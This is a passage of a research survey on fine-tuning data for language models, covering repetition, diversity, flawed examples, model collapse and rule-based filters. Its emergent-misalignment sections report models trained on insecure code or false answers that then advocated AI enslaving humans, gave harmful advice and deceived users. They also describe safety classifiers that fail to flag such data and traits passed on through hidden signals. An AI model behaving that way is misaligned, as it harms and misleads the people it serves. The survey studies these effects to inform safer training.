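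Repetition may not be the only cause of the damage. Unlike in their other runs, O'Neill and colleagues did not lower the learning rate towards the end of one eight-epoch run. That model scored 0.15 on IFEval, compared with 0.39 for the same model trained with the usual schedule. Both had trained on the same examples equally often, so the high learning rate must account for part of the damage, although this comparison rests on a single pair of runs.

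In a follow-up, the researchers compared repeated examples with fresh ones. When they replaced extra passes over 5,000 examples with passes over 10,000 and kept the total number of passes the same, held-out loss fell in all 12 comparisons, by 16% on average. With up to 15,000 examples, two epochs usually still gave the lowest loss. The evidence on response quality is much weaker because the judge scored only 50 examples per model, so a pass rate near one half has a margin of error of about 14 points either way.

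### Why the two studies disagree

The papers' results conflict less than their advice. In the studies by O'Neill and colleagues and by Kopiczko and colleagues, held-out loss rose with more epochs while task performance improved or held steady. O'Neill and colleagues recommend fresh examples mainly because these lower the loss, but loss was a poor guide to the best number of epochs in both studies. Neither study shows that fresh examples produce better responses than repeated ones on the customer tasks.

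There are several other differences:

| | Kopiczko and colleagues | O'Neill and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | No instruction tuning | The 8B model already scored 0.78 on IFEval |
| Training responses | Chains of thought of up to 10,000 tokens | Average of 130 to 3,000 tokens, depending on the task |
| Test of performance | Mathematics and science problems | The task in the training data |
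| Held fixed in the main comparison | Number of updates | Number of examples |
| Check for lost abilities | MMLU | IFEval |

The starting model and the length of the responses probably matter most. A pretrained model that has to write thousands of tokens and then stop must learn a lot about the form of an answer, and after one epoch it usually failed to finish. A model that already follows instructions can write 150 tokens of customer support from the start, so it gains less from repetition and can be harmed more by it. Length can't be the whole explanation, since loss was also lowest by about two epochs on the docs task, where responses averaged 3,000 tokens.

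In the main experiment by O'Neill and colleagues, eight epochs involved eight times as many updates as one epoch, so the damage to instruction following could come from longer training of any sort rather than from repetition. Kopiczko and colleagues kept the number of updates equal and found that repetition did less damage than new data. However, they measured knowledge, and a model can retain its knowledge while getting worse at keeping to a word limit. Settling this would require running IFEval on models trained with equal numbers of updates but different numbers of distinct examples.

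For now, the number of epochs should depend on the goal of fine-tuning. Dozens of epochs can make sense for teaching a pretrained model to reason at length, but two is a safer starting point for adapting a finished assistant to a narrow task. In the second case, abilities that the task does not use should be tested separately.

### Diversity at a fixed size

Epoch experiments involve exact copies. To test whether it matters when examples have similar content in different words, researchers can build datasets of equal size that vary in breadth. Li, Li and colleagues (2025) did this in *From Macro to Micro* with hundreds of models, mostly versions of Llama-2-7B. They collected 117,000 prompts from open datasets, removed duplicates, and had a 70-billion-parameter Llama model write new responses to all of them so that quality would be roughly even. They then built sets of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000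 examples from this pool.

They varied the diversity of topics, tags and tokens. To vary topics, they grouped texts by embedding similarity and drew examples from few or many groups. To vary tags, they had a model label each text with short descriptions of its content and purpose, then changed the number of different tags. To vary tokens, they changed how many different moderately common tokens a dataset contained, leaving out very common ones such as "the" and rare ones such as names. They applied each method once to the prompts and once to the responses, usually with seven levels of diversity.

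A judge compared each model's answers with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples, on a scale where 50 means equally good. The table shows how many points the score changed from the least to the most diverse dataset, based on a straight line fitted to the results:

| What varied | 10,000 examples | 20,000 examples | 30,000 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topics of prompts | +2.4 | +1.7 | +1.5 |
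| Tags of prompts | +4.9 | +3.8 | +2.1 |
| Tokens in prompts | −5.5 | −2.8 | −1.8 |
| Topics of responses | +0.7 | +1.0 | +0.6 |
| Tags of responses | +3.6 | +1.7 | +2.0 |
| Tokens in responses | +5.4 | +6.7 | +10.1 |

A wider range of topics helped a little. For prompts, the effect shrank as the datasets grew. Broad coverage may matter less when there are more examples, or the larger datasets may have been less narrow, since 30,000 examples from a pool of 117,000 can't all come from a few topics.

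The variety of tokens in the responses had the largest effect. This could have been a side effect of length, because longer responses contain a greater variety of tokens and models trained on them scored higher. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with responses of about 500 tokens each, and the effect remained. They also found it in Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B. But when they measured variety in whole words instead of tokens, more variety brought no clear benefit. If varied language were what improved the scores, a greater variety of words should have improved them too, so the reason for the effect is uncertain.

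The judge was the same model that had written the training responses, so it may have favoured student models that imitated it well. The researchers report that other judges gave consistent results. A more basic limit is that they removed duplicates before they started, so their narrow datasets contained many examples on the same subjects but few that repeated one another outright. The small effect of topic diversity suggests that overlap in subject does little harm, but the study doesn't show what happens when half of a dataset consists of paraphrases.

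### More examples and familiar examples

Models may not improve steadily as a fine-tuning dataset grows, even when the added examples are distinct. *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments* (Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned 1,070 models, using 12 base models of about 7 billion parameters and ten English datasets. For three of the base models, it compared random samples of 1,000 and 20,000 examples from the datasets. The larger samples had no consistent advantage across 12 benchmarks in mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following.

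The researchers never varied the overlap between examples, so this was not a test of redundancy, but it suggests why redundancy may do little damage in general instruction tuning. If 19,000 extra examples make no consistent difference, losing some of them to duplication should matter little too. This reasoning would not hold for a task where models keep improving with more data. O'Neill and colleagues found such a case in their leasing dataset, where tripling the number of fresh examples lowered the held-out loss by about 20%.

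Harada and colleagues also found that, of the dataset properties they tested, perplexity before fine-tuning best predicted how much a model would improve. Datasets with lower perplexity, meaning text the base model could already predict well, led to larger gains on many tasks. The length of the examples and their similarity to the benchmark were weaker predictors. This fits the idea that fine-tuning mostly draws out existing abilities, because a model has little new to learn from text it can already predict. But the comparison covers only ten datasets, which differ in subject, format and origin as well as in perplexity, so it does not show that keeping only the most predictable examples would improve a given dataset.

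### Duplicate rates in failed runs

Some correlational evidence points the other way. In *TuneAhead*, Luo, Long and colleagues (2026) built a tool that predicts the result of a fine-tuning run before the full run starts. They collected more than 1,300 LoRA runs on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with datasets of 500 to 25,000 examples, and recorded each model's MMLU score. They then trained a statistical model to predict that score from 24 measurements. Fourteen described the dataset, including its rate of approximate duplicates, and ten came from a trial run of 100 updates.

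The predictions were within three points of the true score 95% of the time. The researchers found that the stability of the loss in the trial run was among the most important measurements. Among the measurements of the data, the duplicate rate and the share of unusual examples were the strongest signs of a poor result. One failed run had a duplicate rate of 0.769, compared with a median of 0.387 for successful runs.

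These rates are hard to interpret. The paper defines the duplicate rate as the share of all pairs of examples that are near-duplicates. Under that definition, a dataset made up of equal-sized groups of copies would reach 0.387 only if it had fewer than three groups, which is implausible for a typical successful run. The researchers probably calculated the rate another way, such as the share of examples with at least one near-duplicate. Either way, using 0.387 as a target for other datasets would be a mistake.

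Luo and colleagues then repaired the failed run, and its MMLU score rose from 20.2% to 48.7%. They removed semantic duplicates and unusual examples, but they also cut the learning rate by two-thirds and changed two settings of the optimiser, the algorithm that calculates the updates. Any of these changes could have caused the improvement. MMLU questions have four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the original 20.2% looks more like the result of a training run that went badly wrong than of duplicates slightly reducing what the model learned.

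The correlation across the 1,300 runs has a similar weakness. The researchers made their datasets by sampling, selecting subjects, adding wrong labels and having models write new examples, but they did not vary the duplicate rate separately. Datasets with many duplicates may also have been worse in other ways, so the duplicate rate could predict performance well even if duplicates did not affect it.

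### The missing experiment

A straightforward way to separate these causes is to add near-duplicates to a clean fine-tuning set at several known rates, keep the dataset size and number of updates fixed, and measure task performance. No such experiment seems to have been published.

*Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity* (2025) comes closest to answering this question. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-Neo, a 1.3-billion-parameter model, on question-answer pairs, including near-duplicates of some pairs. They scored the model's answers against the reference answers using BLEU, which measures shared wording from 0 to 1. In the examples they selected, the score was 0.499 for a question with near-duplicates in the training data, 0.086 for a question that appeared once, and 0.062 for one that did not appear.

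Near-duplicates can therefore greatly increase memorisation during fine-tuning, as they do in pretraining. But memorisation does not necessarily make a model worse at new questions. In experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, models that had completely memorised their training data were often among the best.

Deduplication experiments also address this question, but less directly. OpenThoughts, a project that builds open reasoning datasets, compared several deduplication settings as part of a larger pipeline. Such a comparison shows whether removing the duplicates in a particular dataset helps, but not how the effect changes as the duplicate rate rises.

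## What do wrong or careless examples do to a model?

Low-quality examples can reduce a model's ability, so that it solves fewer problems or gets more facts wrong. One large model lost little ability when trained on long reasoning examples with wrong answers, but much more when the reasoning steps were out of order. Low-quality examples can also change a model's conduct while its scores on ability tests stay the same. The model may then deceive users or give dangerous advice, even on subjects that the training data never mentioned.

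### Wrong answers and scrambled reasoning

Li, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, tested which faults in reasoning examples matter most. They had QwQ-32B-Preview solve hard mathematics problems and kept 4,618 solutions with correct answers. They fine-tuned one copy of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on these solutions and others on damaged data. The untuned model averaged 54.2% on four mathematics tests, compared with 66.3% for the model trained on correct solutions and 63.1% for a model trained on an equal number of solutions with wrong final answers.

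Wrong answers therefore reduced the improvement by only about a quarter, and that may overstate the harm. Most of the gap comes from AIME 2024, where one model solved 12 of 30 problems and the other nine. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw no clear harm when they trained a smaller student model on wrong solutions.

The researchers then damaged the correct solutions in other ways. They replaced digits with random ones, or removed sentences with words such as "wait" that signal a change of mind. They also had a model split each chain of thought into steps, then shuffled the steps, deleted them or swapped in steps from other solutions. The table shows the average accuracy on the four tests:

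| Damage | 20–33% altered | 50–70% altered | All altered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random digits | 64.5% | 62.0% | 2.7% |
| "Wait" sentences removed | 62.3% | 65.9% | 63.0% |
| Steps shuffled | 62.3% | 57.2% | 56.1% |
| Steps deleted | 62.3% | 53.5% | 49.5% |
| Steps from other solutions | 63.7% | 52.0% | 44.5% |

Simple arithmetic probably explains the sudden collapse with random digits. If 70% of digits are replaced at random, sometimes with the original digit, the right digit still appears about 37% of the time and each wrong one about 7%, so the right digit remains the best guess. When every digit is random, all ten are equally likely, and the student learns to write meaningless numbers. This suggests that random errors do less harm than consistent ones, which all push the student towards the same wrong answer.

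Shuffling the reasoning steps did more damage, even though each step was still sound. A model trained on fully shuffled reasoning learned the vocabulary of careful reasoning but not the logic that connects the steps. It began more than 92% of its responses with words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

Correct examples can do harm too. Deleting every reasoning step from the examples left only the clean written solution that followed the chain of thought. Training on these solutions lowered the average score to nearly five points below the untuned model's. In a separate run, Li, Cao and colleagues used short, worked solutions from an existing dataset, and the average fell to about 44%. The student already reasoned better than these examples taught it to. A filter that checks only final answers would have kept all of these examples.

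### Systematic errors and a small student

Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found far greater damage. They fine-tuned OLMo-2-1B, a small model that had not been instruction-tuned, on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems with short solutions. To create wrong solutions, they first sorted a model's real mistakes into six types, such as arithmetic slips, wrong operators and forgotten steps, then wrote software to insert one such mistake into a correct solution and recalculate everything that followed from it.

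The researchers varied the type of error, its position, the share of damaged examples, and whether the reasoning, the final answer or both were wrong. This gave 361 training runs, including one on clean data for comparison. They counted a test problem as solved if at least one of two attempts was right. The model trained on clean data solved 43.6% of the problems, while models trained entirely on damaged examples solved 13.8% on average. The worst dataset reduced accuracy almost to zero.

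Examples with correct reasoning and a wrong answer did the most damage, and those with wrong reasoning and the right answer did the least. This suggests that the drop in scores overstates how much ability the models lost. The test scored only the final number, so a model that had learned to write a wrong number after sound reasoning would fail however well it reasoned.

The next stage of the experiment supports the view that fine-tuning mainly needed to teach the layout of an answer, which even wrong sums could do. The researchers trained each model further with reinforcement learning, rewarding correct final answers to the original problems. The model first fine-tuned on clean data reached 60.7%, and every model fine-tuned on damaged GSM8K data came within two points of it. Models fine-tuned on just eight three-line sums with wrong answers reached 69.3%, while reinforcement learning without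 any prior fine-tuning reached only 35.0%.

These results come from one small model and one easy dataset. If a developer stops after SFT, the damage remains, because repairing it takes further training.

This result contrasts sharply with that of Li, Cao and colleagues, who also trained a model only on solutions with wrong final answers. Their 32-billion-parameter student was about 32 times larger and already good at mathematics. A strong teacher's wrong solution to a hard problem may also contain many correct steps, while an altered equation can spoil most of a short solution to an easy problem. Neither experiment separates the effect of the student's size from that of the type of error.

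### True facts that the student does not know

An accurate example can still be bad for a particular student model. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested whether training a model on unfamiliar facts makes it fabricate others. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a pretrained Google model, and short questions such as "Where is Paris located?"

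To find out what the model knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples. For each set, they recorded the model's most likely answer and 16 randomly sampled ones. They classed a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong. They then built training sets of equal size from facts that the model knew to different degrees, and measured accuracy on new questions:

| How often the model had been right | Accuracy at the best stopping point | Accuracy after 50 epochs |
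|---|---|---|
| Most likely answer always right | 40.5% | 40.0% |
| Most likely answer sometimes right | 43.6% | 43.2% |
| Only some sampled answers right | 39.2% | 35.4% |
| Never right | 37.5% | 25.8% |

The best stopping point usually came after five to ten epochs, when the model had learned most of the known facts in mixed training sets but few of the unknown ones. Longer training on unknown facts damaged knowledge the model already had. Its accuracy on test questions it had always answered correctly before fine-tuning fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs.

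The researchers summed up the effect in a formula, fitted to results from many mixtures and epochs:

$$\text{accuracy} = 36.9 + 7.3K - 8.3U$$

Here $K$ is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned, and $U$ is the same share for unknown facts. In a set that is half unknown, learning all the unknown facts should lower accuracy by about 4.2 points. In the researchers' run with such a set, accuracy fell from 43.0% to 38.8%. The same pattern appeared, more weakly, on types of question that were not in the training data.

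They also removed the unknown facts and trained again. This made almost no difference at the best stopping point, but after 50 epochs the filtered data gave clearly better results, even though there was less of it. Dozens of epochs worked well for long reasoning examples, but the same schedule could harm a model trained on many new facts.

Another remedy was to keep the unknown questions but change their answers to "I don't know". The model then answered 59% of the test questions and got 61.8% of those right. It was more reliable when it answered, but it got only about 36% of all questions right, compared with 43% for the model that answered everything.

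The mechanism is uncertain. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) cites evidence that newly learned answers become more probable even in unrelated contexts, which could make a model produce them where they don't belong. The main experiment covers only one model and short answers, but it suggests a risk for synthetic data, because a strong teacher model can supply many facts that its student hasn't learned. Checking answers against an encyclopaedia would not remove these facts, since they are true.

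### Model collapse over several generations

When models train on the output of earlier models, errors can build up from one generation to the next. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this model collapse in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. In the simplest case, the first model trains on real data and generates a synthetic dataset. A second model trains only on that dataset and generates another, and so on.

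Rare material disappears first. Suppose one text in 1,000 deals with an unusual subject, and each model generates 1,000 texts to train the next. The chance that none of them covers the subject is $0.999^{1000}$, or about 37%. If none does, the next model can't learn the subject from its data, and neither can any later model. Common material can vanish the same way, but more slowly, so the output narrows over time. Imperfect training and the limits of what a model can represent also add errors, which later models copy.

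Shumailov and colleagues tested this with OPT-125m, a small language model, and a collection of Wikipedia articles. Fine-tuning on the real articles cut the model's perplexity on new text from 115 to 34. They then trained a series of models, each on text generated by the one before. Later models did worse on real text and sometimes produced passages that the first model would almost never have written. When they kept a random 10% of the real data in each round, performance fell only slightly, although these runs also used ten epochs instead of five.

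"Collapse" is a strong word for this result. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, re-examined an earlier version of the experiment and found that the models did not keep getting worse. Perplexity rose at first, then fell and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, objected that developers rarely throw away old data. They trained series of small language models on children's stories. In some series, they replaced the previous data with each model's output, and in others they added the output to the real data and all earlier output. Loss on held-out stories rose with each generation when new data replaced old, but stayed level or fell when the data accumulated.

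Their mathematical explanation uses linear regression with $d$ inputs and $T$ new examples per generation. If $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the noise in the labels, the error of the first model, trained on real data, is $c = \sigma^2 d/(T-d-1)$. The error of the $n$-th model is then

$$E_{\text{replace}} = c\,n \qquad\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = c\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le c\,\frac{\pi^2}{6}$$

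If each generation's synthetic data replaces the previous data, every generation adds as much squared error as the first. If the data accumulates instead, the $i$-th batch makes up only $1/i$ of the data when it arrives, so its noise adds $1/i^2$ as much squared error. After ten generations, the squared error is ten times the first generation's with replacement and 1.55 times with accumulation.

The accumulated datasets were also larger, so the researchers ran a control in which each new dataset was just as large but entirely synthetic. Performance still declined, though more slowly, which shows that both the retained data and the dataset size mattered. Accumulation does not always prevent decline, since error kept rising slowly in their experiments with an image model.

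Part of the remaining dispute is about the definition of model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues counted eight definitions in 28 papers. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result that collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. That result is consistent with the formula if "collapse" means any loss compared with real data alone, because the accumulated error is bounded but still higher than $c$.

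### One round with a stronger teacher

Most synthetic fine-tuning involves one round with a fixed teacher, so errors can't build up over generations of models. In *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?*, Wu, Zhou and Su (2026) proved for a broad class of statistical models that collapse depends on which models learn from which sources. Error stays under control if every model learns, directly or indirectly, from reliable sources that do not change. A student that learns only from a fixed teacher meets this condition, even if all its data is synthetic.

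The regression model makes the cost of a single round easy to see. If the teacher trained on $T_t$ real examples and then labelled $T_s$ new ones for the student, the student's expected error is

$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T_t-d-1} + \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T_s-d-1}$$

The first term is the error the student gets from the teacher, and the second is the error it would have had with real labels. With 100 inputs, 100,000 real examples for the teacher and 1,000 for the student, the first term adds less than 1%. A strong teacher is therefore a good substitute for real data in this model.

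Real teachers also make systematic mistakes, and have habits that suit them better than their students. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) reports that Qwen3-8B, after training on DeepSeek R1's solutions, adopted R1's tendency to branch frequently into new approaches, which may have kept it from reaching correct answers. One round of training is enough to pass on such a fault, but the research on model collapse becomes more relevant if a developer uses each student as the next teacher and discards the original data.

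### From insecure code to broad misalignment

Bad fine-tuning data can make a model broadly misaligned, a surprising effect that ability tests would not have revealed. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) describe fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding examples, an experiment they first reported in February 2025. In each example, a user asked for help and the response was code with a security flaw, without any comment or warning.

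The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. In conversations that had nothing to do with code, it also began to claim that AI should enslave humans, give harmful or illegal advice, and praise Nazi ideology. It gave such answers to a selected set of harmless questions 20% of the time, compared with 0% for the original model. The rate was about 50% for the newer GPT-4.1. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning that training on a narrow task leads to harmful behaviour across many others.

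Betley and colleagues ran three controls. They trained one model on secure code, another on examples of an assistant complying with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code as in the original experiment, but with prompts in which the user asked for it, for example for teaching. None showed similar misalignment. The third control is the most informative because it shows that the insecure code alone is not enough to cause the misalignment. They suggest that the apparent intent matters, because in the original data the assistant gives flawed code to someone who trusts it.

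Other researchers have since produced the effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous recommendations for extreme sports. The resulting models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time. Incorrect data written by humans can cause it too, but models trained on that data also tended to become incoherent. The datasets in these experiments usually consist largely or entirely of bad examples, so the rates are weak evidence of what happens when one answer in 50 is careless.

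### Training against what the model already represents

Under the latest explanation, data that looks harmless can also cause misalignment. *Knowingly Wrong* (Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues, 2026) argues that misalignment comes from training a model to give answers that it still represents as false, which the paper calls a conflict with the model's beliefs. The paper measures belief by the probability the model gives each option in a multiple-choice question, and by a probe, a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activity whether it treats a statement as true.

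Researchers had a model write wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports, then rewrite them three times to make them worse. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness and fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on each level. For models trained on the mathematics answers, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the worst. General ability hardly changed. Models trained on correct answers gave misaligned answers at the normal rate.

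After fine-tuning, the models wrote wrong answers but still gave the true ones higher probability in multiple-choice questions. This supports disbelief as the explanation, but answers that are more wrong may also look more deliberately deceptive, so the experiment can't separate the effect of disbelief from that of apparent intent to deceive.

A second experiment presented the same falsehoods in two ways. For each of 12 recent facts, the researchers created two false datasets. For the first, they instructed the model writing the data to assert the false fact and never admit that it was false. For the second, they gave it a description of a coherent world in which the false fact was true. Models trained on the second dataset were less misaligned for 11 of the 12 facts, and the probe suggested that they had accepted the false fact more fully. In models trained on the first, misalignment rose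 with the strength of the remaining belief in the true fact.

This is the best evidence for the explanation so far, though 12 facts are few and the two versions also differed in wording. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) calls the cause of emergent misalignment contested and notes that measured rates can change substantially with the judge or the scoring threshold. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) reviews other explanations, including the idea that bad examples shift the model towards a general "persona" that behaves badly everywhere. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial features of the data. They also found that controlling for response length removed most of the apparent quick recovery that earlier work had attributed to a little good data.

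Ordinary synthetic data probably most resembles the mildest level of wrongness, which included mostly correct solutions. Occasional errors by a teacher model are therefore unlikely to make a student model behave maliciously. Consistently false answers to questions the student can already answer are more dangerous, even on a harmless subject like cooking.

Filters that look for harmful content offer little protection. In the experiment with the 12 facts, a safety classifier flagged at most 2.2% of any false dataset and a model judge at most 1.2%, although both caught most of the openly harmful medical and financial advice. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that some traits can pass from a teacher model to a student model even through filtered data. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that bad examples with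 little effect on their own can change a model's behaviour when developers mix them with clean ones.

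## What do rule-based filters remove, and does removing it help?

Rule-based filters remove examples with visible faults, such as cut-off responses, stock refusals and agent runs that never finished the task. In most published comparisons, models trained on filtered data did better, usually by a few points, though researchers often don't report whether the filtered and unfiltered datasets were the same size. Rules also remove good examples that look like bad ones. They miss well-written false answers, and they can miss traits that a teacher model passes on through harmless-looking data.

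### The common rules

A rule costs little to run, gives the same result every time, and lets a developer see exactly why it removed an example. Each of the common rules targets a particular fault, and each can make mistakes:

| Rule | Fault it targets | Good example it may remove |
|---|---|---|
| Length limits | Empty, cut-off or rambling responses | "Yes" as the answer to a yes-or-no question |
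| Banned phrases | Needless refusals, greetings, a teacher's remarks about itself | An honest "I don't have access to your calendar" |
| Language check | Responses in a language the user did not ask for | A translation into French |
| Format check | Broken JSON, unclosed code blocks, missing final answers | Faulty code that the user wants explained |
| Repeated passages | Text that loops | A song with a chorus |
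| Conflicting answers | Different answers to one input, of which at least one may be wrong | Two good poems on the same subject |
| Tool-call check | Calls to tools that don't exist, or calls without required details | A call to a tool that the developer forgot to list |

Developers add other rules to suit their data. *Gemma* (2024), Google's report on a family of open models, lists four targets for filtering synthetic fine-tuning data: personal information, unsafe responses, duplicates and mistaken self-identification, where a model gives the wrong name or maker for itself. Filtering with a list of company and product names would catch many self-identification errors, but it would also flag ordinary questions about those companies.

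### A small example

Suppose a developer applies three rules to five invented examples. A response must have between 5 and 50 words, must not contain "I can't", and must end with a full stop, question mark or exclamation mark.

| Prompt | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|
| How do I peel a boiled egg? | Crack it all over, then start at the wide end. | Kept |
| How do I make an omelette? | Sure, happy to help! | Removed: too short |
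| How do I poach an egg? | Bring the water to a simmer, add some vinegar, then | Removed: no final punctuation |
| Are the eggs in my fridge still safe? | I can't tell from here. Check the date on the box. | Removed: banned phrase |
| How long does a hard-boiled egg take? | About forty seconds in boiling water. | Kept |

The omelette and poaching examples deserved removal. Removing the fridge example was a mistake, because the response is honest and useful. If the filter removes every response like it, the student model has no examples of stating that it lacks the information to answer. Google's developers included data that encouraged hedging and refusals when training Gemma, and found that it improved factual accuracy without harming other measures. The filter also misses the last response, which is false but breaks no rule.

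A developer can estimate how often a filter makes mistakes by having people check a sample of its decisions. *3DCodeFactory* (2026), on training agents to write code for 3D scenes, did this for a filter that used a model to grade each run against a rubric. Of the rejected runs checked, 87.2% were defective, so about one removal in eight was a mistake. Filtering still improved the average scores on three benchmarks. A 27-billion-parameter model scored 66.8 after training on the filtered runs and 63.7 after training on randomly sampled, unfiltered ones. A 9-billion-parameter model scored 56.3 and 49.2, respectively.

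### How much different filters remove

Two filters in the same pipeline can remove very different amounts of data. Lee, Cho and Yoo (2023), in *Instruction Tuning with Human Curriculum*, had ChatGPT write 107,000 questions and answers on school and university subjects. They searched for fixed phrases such as "As an AI" to find refusals, which removed 1–2% of the examples. They also retrieved three Wikipedia passages for each question and used a prompt to check whether the passages were relevant, which removed 40–50%.

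Filtering raised the MMLU score of a 13-billion-parameter Llama model by 1.7 to 1.9 points at each of three dataset sizes, even though it shrank the largest dataset from 107,000 examples to 66,000 and the smallest from 30,000 to 15,000. Larger datasets generally gave better results, so the loss of data probably did not cause the improvement. However, the experiments did not include a random baseline of the same size, and the filtered runs also had fewer updates. The comparison is also weak evidence about rules, because the relevance check removed nearly all of the discarded examples.

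Rules remove far more from web pages than from text written by a teacher model. In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (2026), three rules from a standard pretraining pipeline, each applied alone, left 28%, 45% and 50% of a sample of web text. These three and several others together left 13%. If the three rules were independent, they would have left only about 6% ($0.282 \times 0.453 \times 0.504$), so they must often have removed the same pages. A developer therefore cannot predict the effect of combined filters by testing each one alone.

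### SELF-GUIDE: two filters, four combinations

An older experiment shows that a rule's effect can depend on the task. In *SELF-GUIDE*, Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) had Vicuna-7B, an instruction-tuned model, write its own training data for one task at a time. The model received an instruction and up to three worked examples for each task, wrote new inputs, and then answered them. The researchers fine-tuned it on the results.

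They used two filters. The noise filter removed any example that contained a term from a handmade list of greetings, stray characters and similar clutter. The length filter removed any example whose input or output length was more than two standard deviations from the corresponding mean in the worked examples.

With only three worked examples, these limits can be arbitrary. If the example outputs have 8, 10 and 12 words, the filter keeps outputs of 7 to 13 words. If they have 10, 10 and 11 words, it keeps only outputs of 10 or 11 words.

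The researchers trained models with neither filter, with each one alone and with both. They measured accuracy on seven classification tasks, where the answer had to match a label exactly. On four generation tasks, such as paraphrasing a question, they scored shared wording with ROUGE-L:

| Filters used | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 44.4 | 55.3 |
| Noise filter only | 47.7 | 55.7 |
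| Length filter only | 43.6 | 59.6 |
| Both | 47.7 | 59.4 |

Testing all four combinations makes it possible to calculate each filter's effect both with and without the other:

| Effect of adding | Classification | Generation |
|---|---|---|
| Noise filter, without length filter | +3.3 | +0.4 |
| Noise filter, with length filter | +4.1 | −0.2 |
| Length filter, without noise filter | −0.8 | +4.3 |
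| Length filter, with noise filter | 0.0 | +3.7 |

The noise filter improved classification and the length filter improved generation, but each had little effect on the other type of task. Neither filter changed the other's effect by more than a point. A developer who tested the length filter only on classification would have seen little benefit and discarded it.

The scoring method may explain much of this pattern. In classification, "Sure! The answer is positive" counts as wrong when the correct label is "positive", so removing greetings from the training data can raise accuracy without improving the model's judgement. Before fine-tuning, 45% of Vicuna's classification answers contained no valid label, and after the full procedure none did. ROUGE-L, in its usual form, also penalises extra length. A response that contains the whole reference answer but is twice as long has a precision of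 0.5 and a recall of 1, so it scores 0.67.

Another experiment in the paper supports this explanation. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the labels in the classification data with random ones, the trained model scored 42.0, compared with 33.2 for the untuned model and 47.7 for the model trained with the original labels. More than half of the improvement therefore did not require correct labels. Most of it did not require filters either, since the model trained on unfiltered data scored 44.4.

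The paper does not report how many examples remained after each combination of filters, so differences in dataset size may have contributed to the results. The averages also cover few tasks, so an average gain of 4.1 points over seven tasks could come from a gain of about 29 points on just one.

### Filtering the runs of a web agent

More recent experiments have tested filters on agent trajectories, which are records of a model's actions during a task. *BrowserForge* (Tang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) collected 203,238 trajectories, each from a different website, with about 1.8 million steps in total. One model looked at each web page and proposed a task, and another tried to complete it by clicking, typing and scrolling.

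Many of these attempts failed, so a rule-based filter removed trajectories that did not end with the action "finish" or had a malformed sequence of actions. A larger model then used the last three screenshots of each remaining trajectory to judge whether the agent had completed the task. Only about 30% of the steps passed both filters. The researchers then had another model rewrite the reasoning for 200,000 of these steps in a consistent style.

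They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on each version of the data for three epochs and tested it on 300 tasks on live websites:

| Training data | Success rate | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None (untuned model) | 25.7% | 77 |
| Raw trajectories | 24.0% | 72 |
| Rule-based filter only | 27.0% | 81 |
| Model judge only | 29.0% | 87 |
| Both filters | 31.0% | 93 |
| Both filters and rewritten reasoning | 33.3% | 100 |

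Training on raw trajectories left the model slightly worse than no training. Compared with using the raw trajectories, the rule-based filter alone added 3 points, the judge alone added 5, and the two together added 7. The judge probably helped more because only it can detect when an agent ends with "finish" without having done what the user asked.

The order of the results is plausible, but the differences between successive results are uncertain. With 300 tasks, the difference between two success rates has a margin of error of about seven percentage points, or 21 tasks, if the results are independent. The rule-based filter's two gains were nine and six tasks. Only the 28-task difference between the raw data and the full system is clearly larger than the margin of error.

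The datasets may also have differed in size. Tang, Shen and colleagues say the versions differed only in how the data was cleaned, but they give the number of training steps only for the full system. If the other versions contained everything that passed their filters, the raw dataset was about nine times as large as the final one, and the model trained on it received about nine times as many updates. In a separate experiment with clean data, doubling the dataset from 100,000 to 200,000 steps raised the success rate from 27.3% to 33.3%, nearly as much as the two filters together did. A fair comparison would therefore use 200,000 randomly chosen steps from each version.

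Even the full system did not teach the model to finish reliably. All the training trajectories ended with "finish", but in a sample of 100 test runs, only 11 ended properly. In another 71, the model got stuck clicking the same spot, going back or scrolling.

Other recent papers also report gains from rule-based filters. *Accordion-Thinking* (2026), which trains models to summarise their reasoning as they go, compared strict and lax instructions to the teacher, each with and without a filter. The filter improved accuracy with both sets of instructions, and the strict instructions also helped substantially. Better instructions can therefore prevent some faults that a filter would otherwise have to remove.

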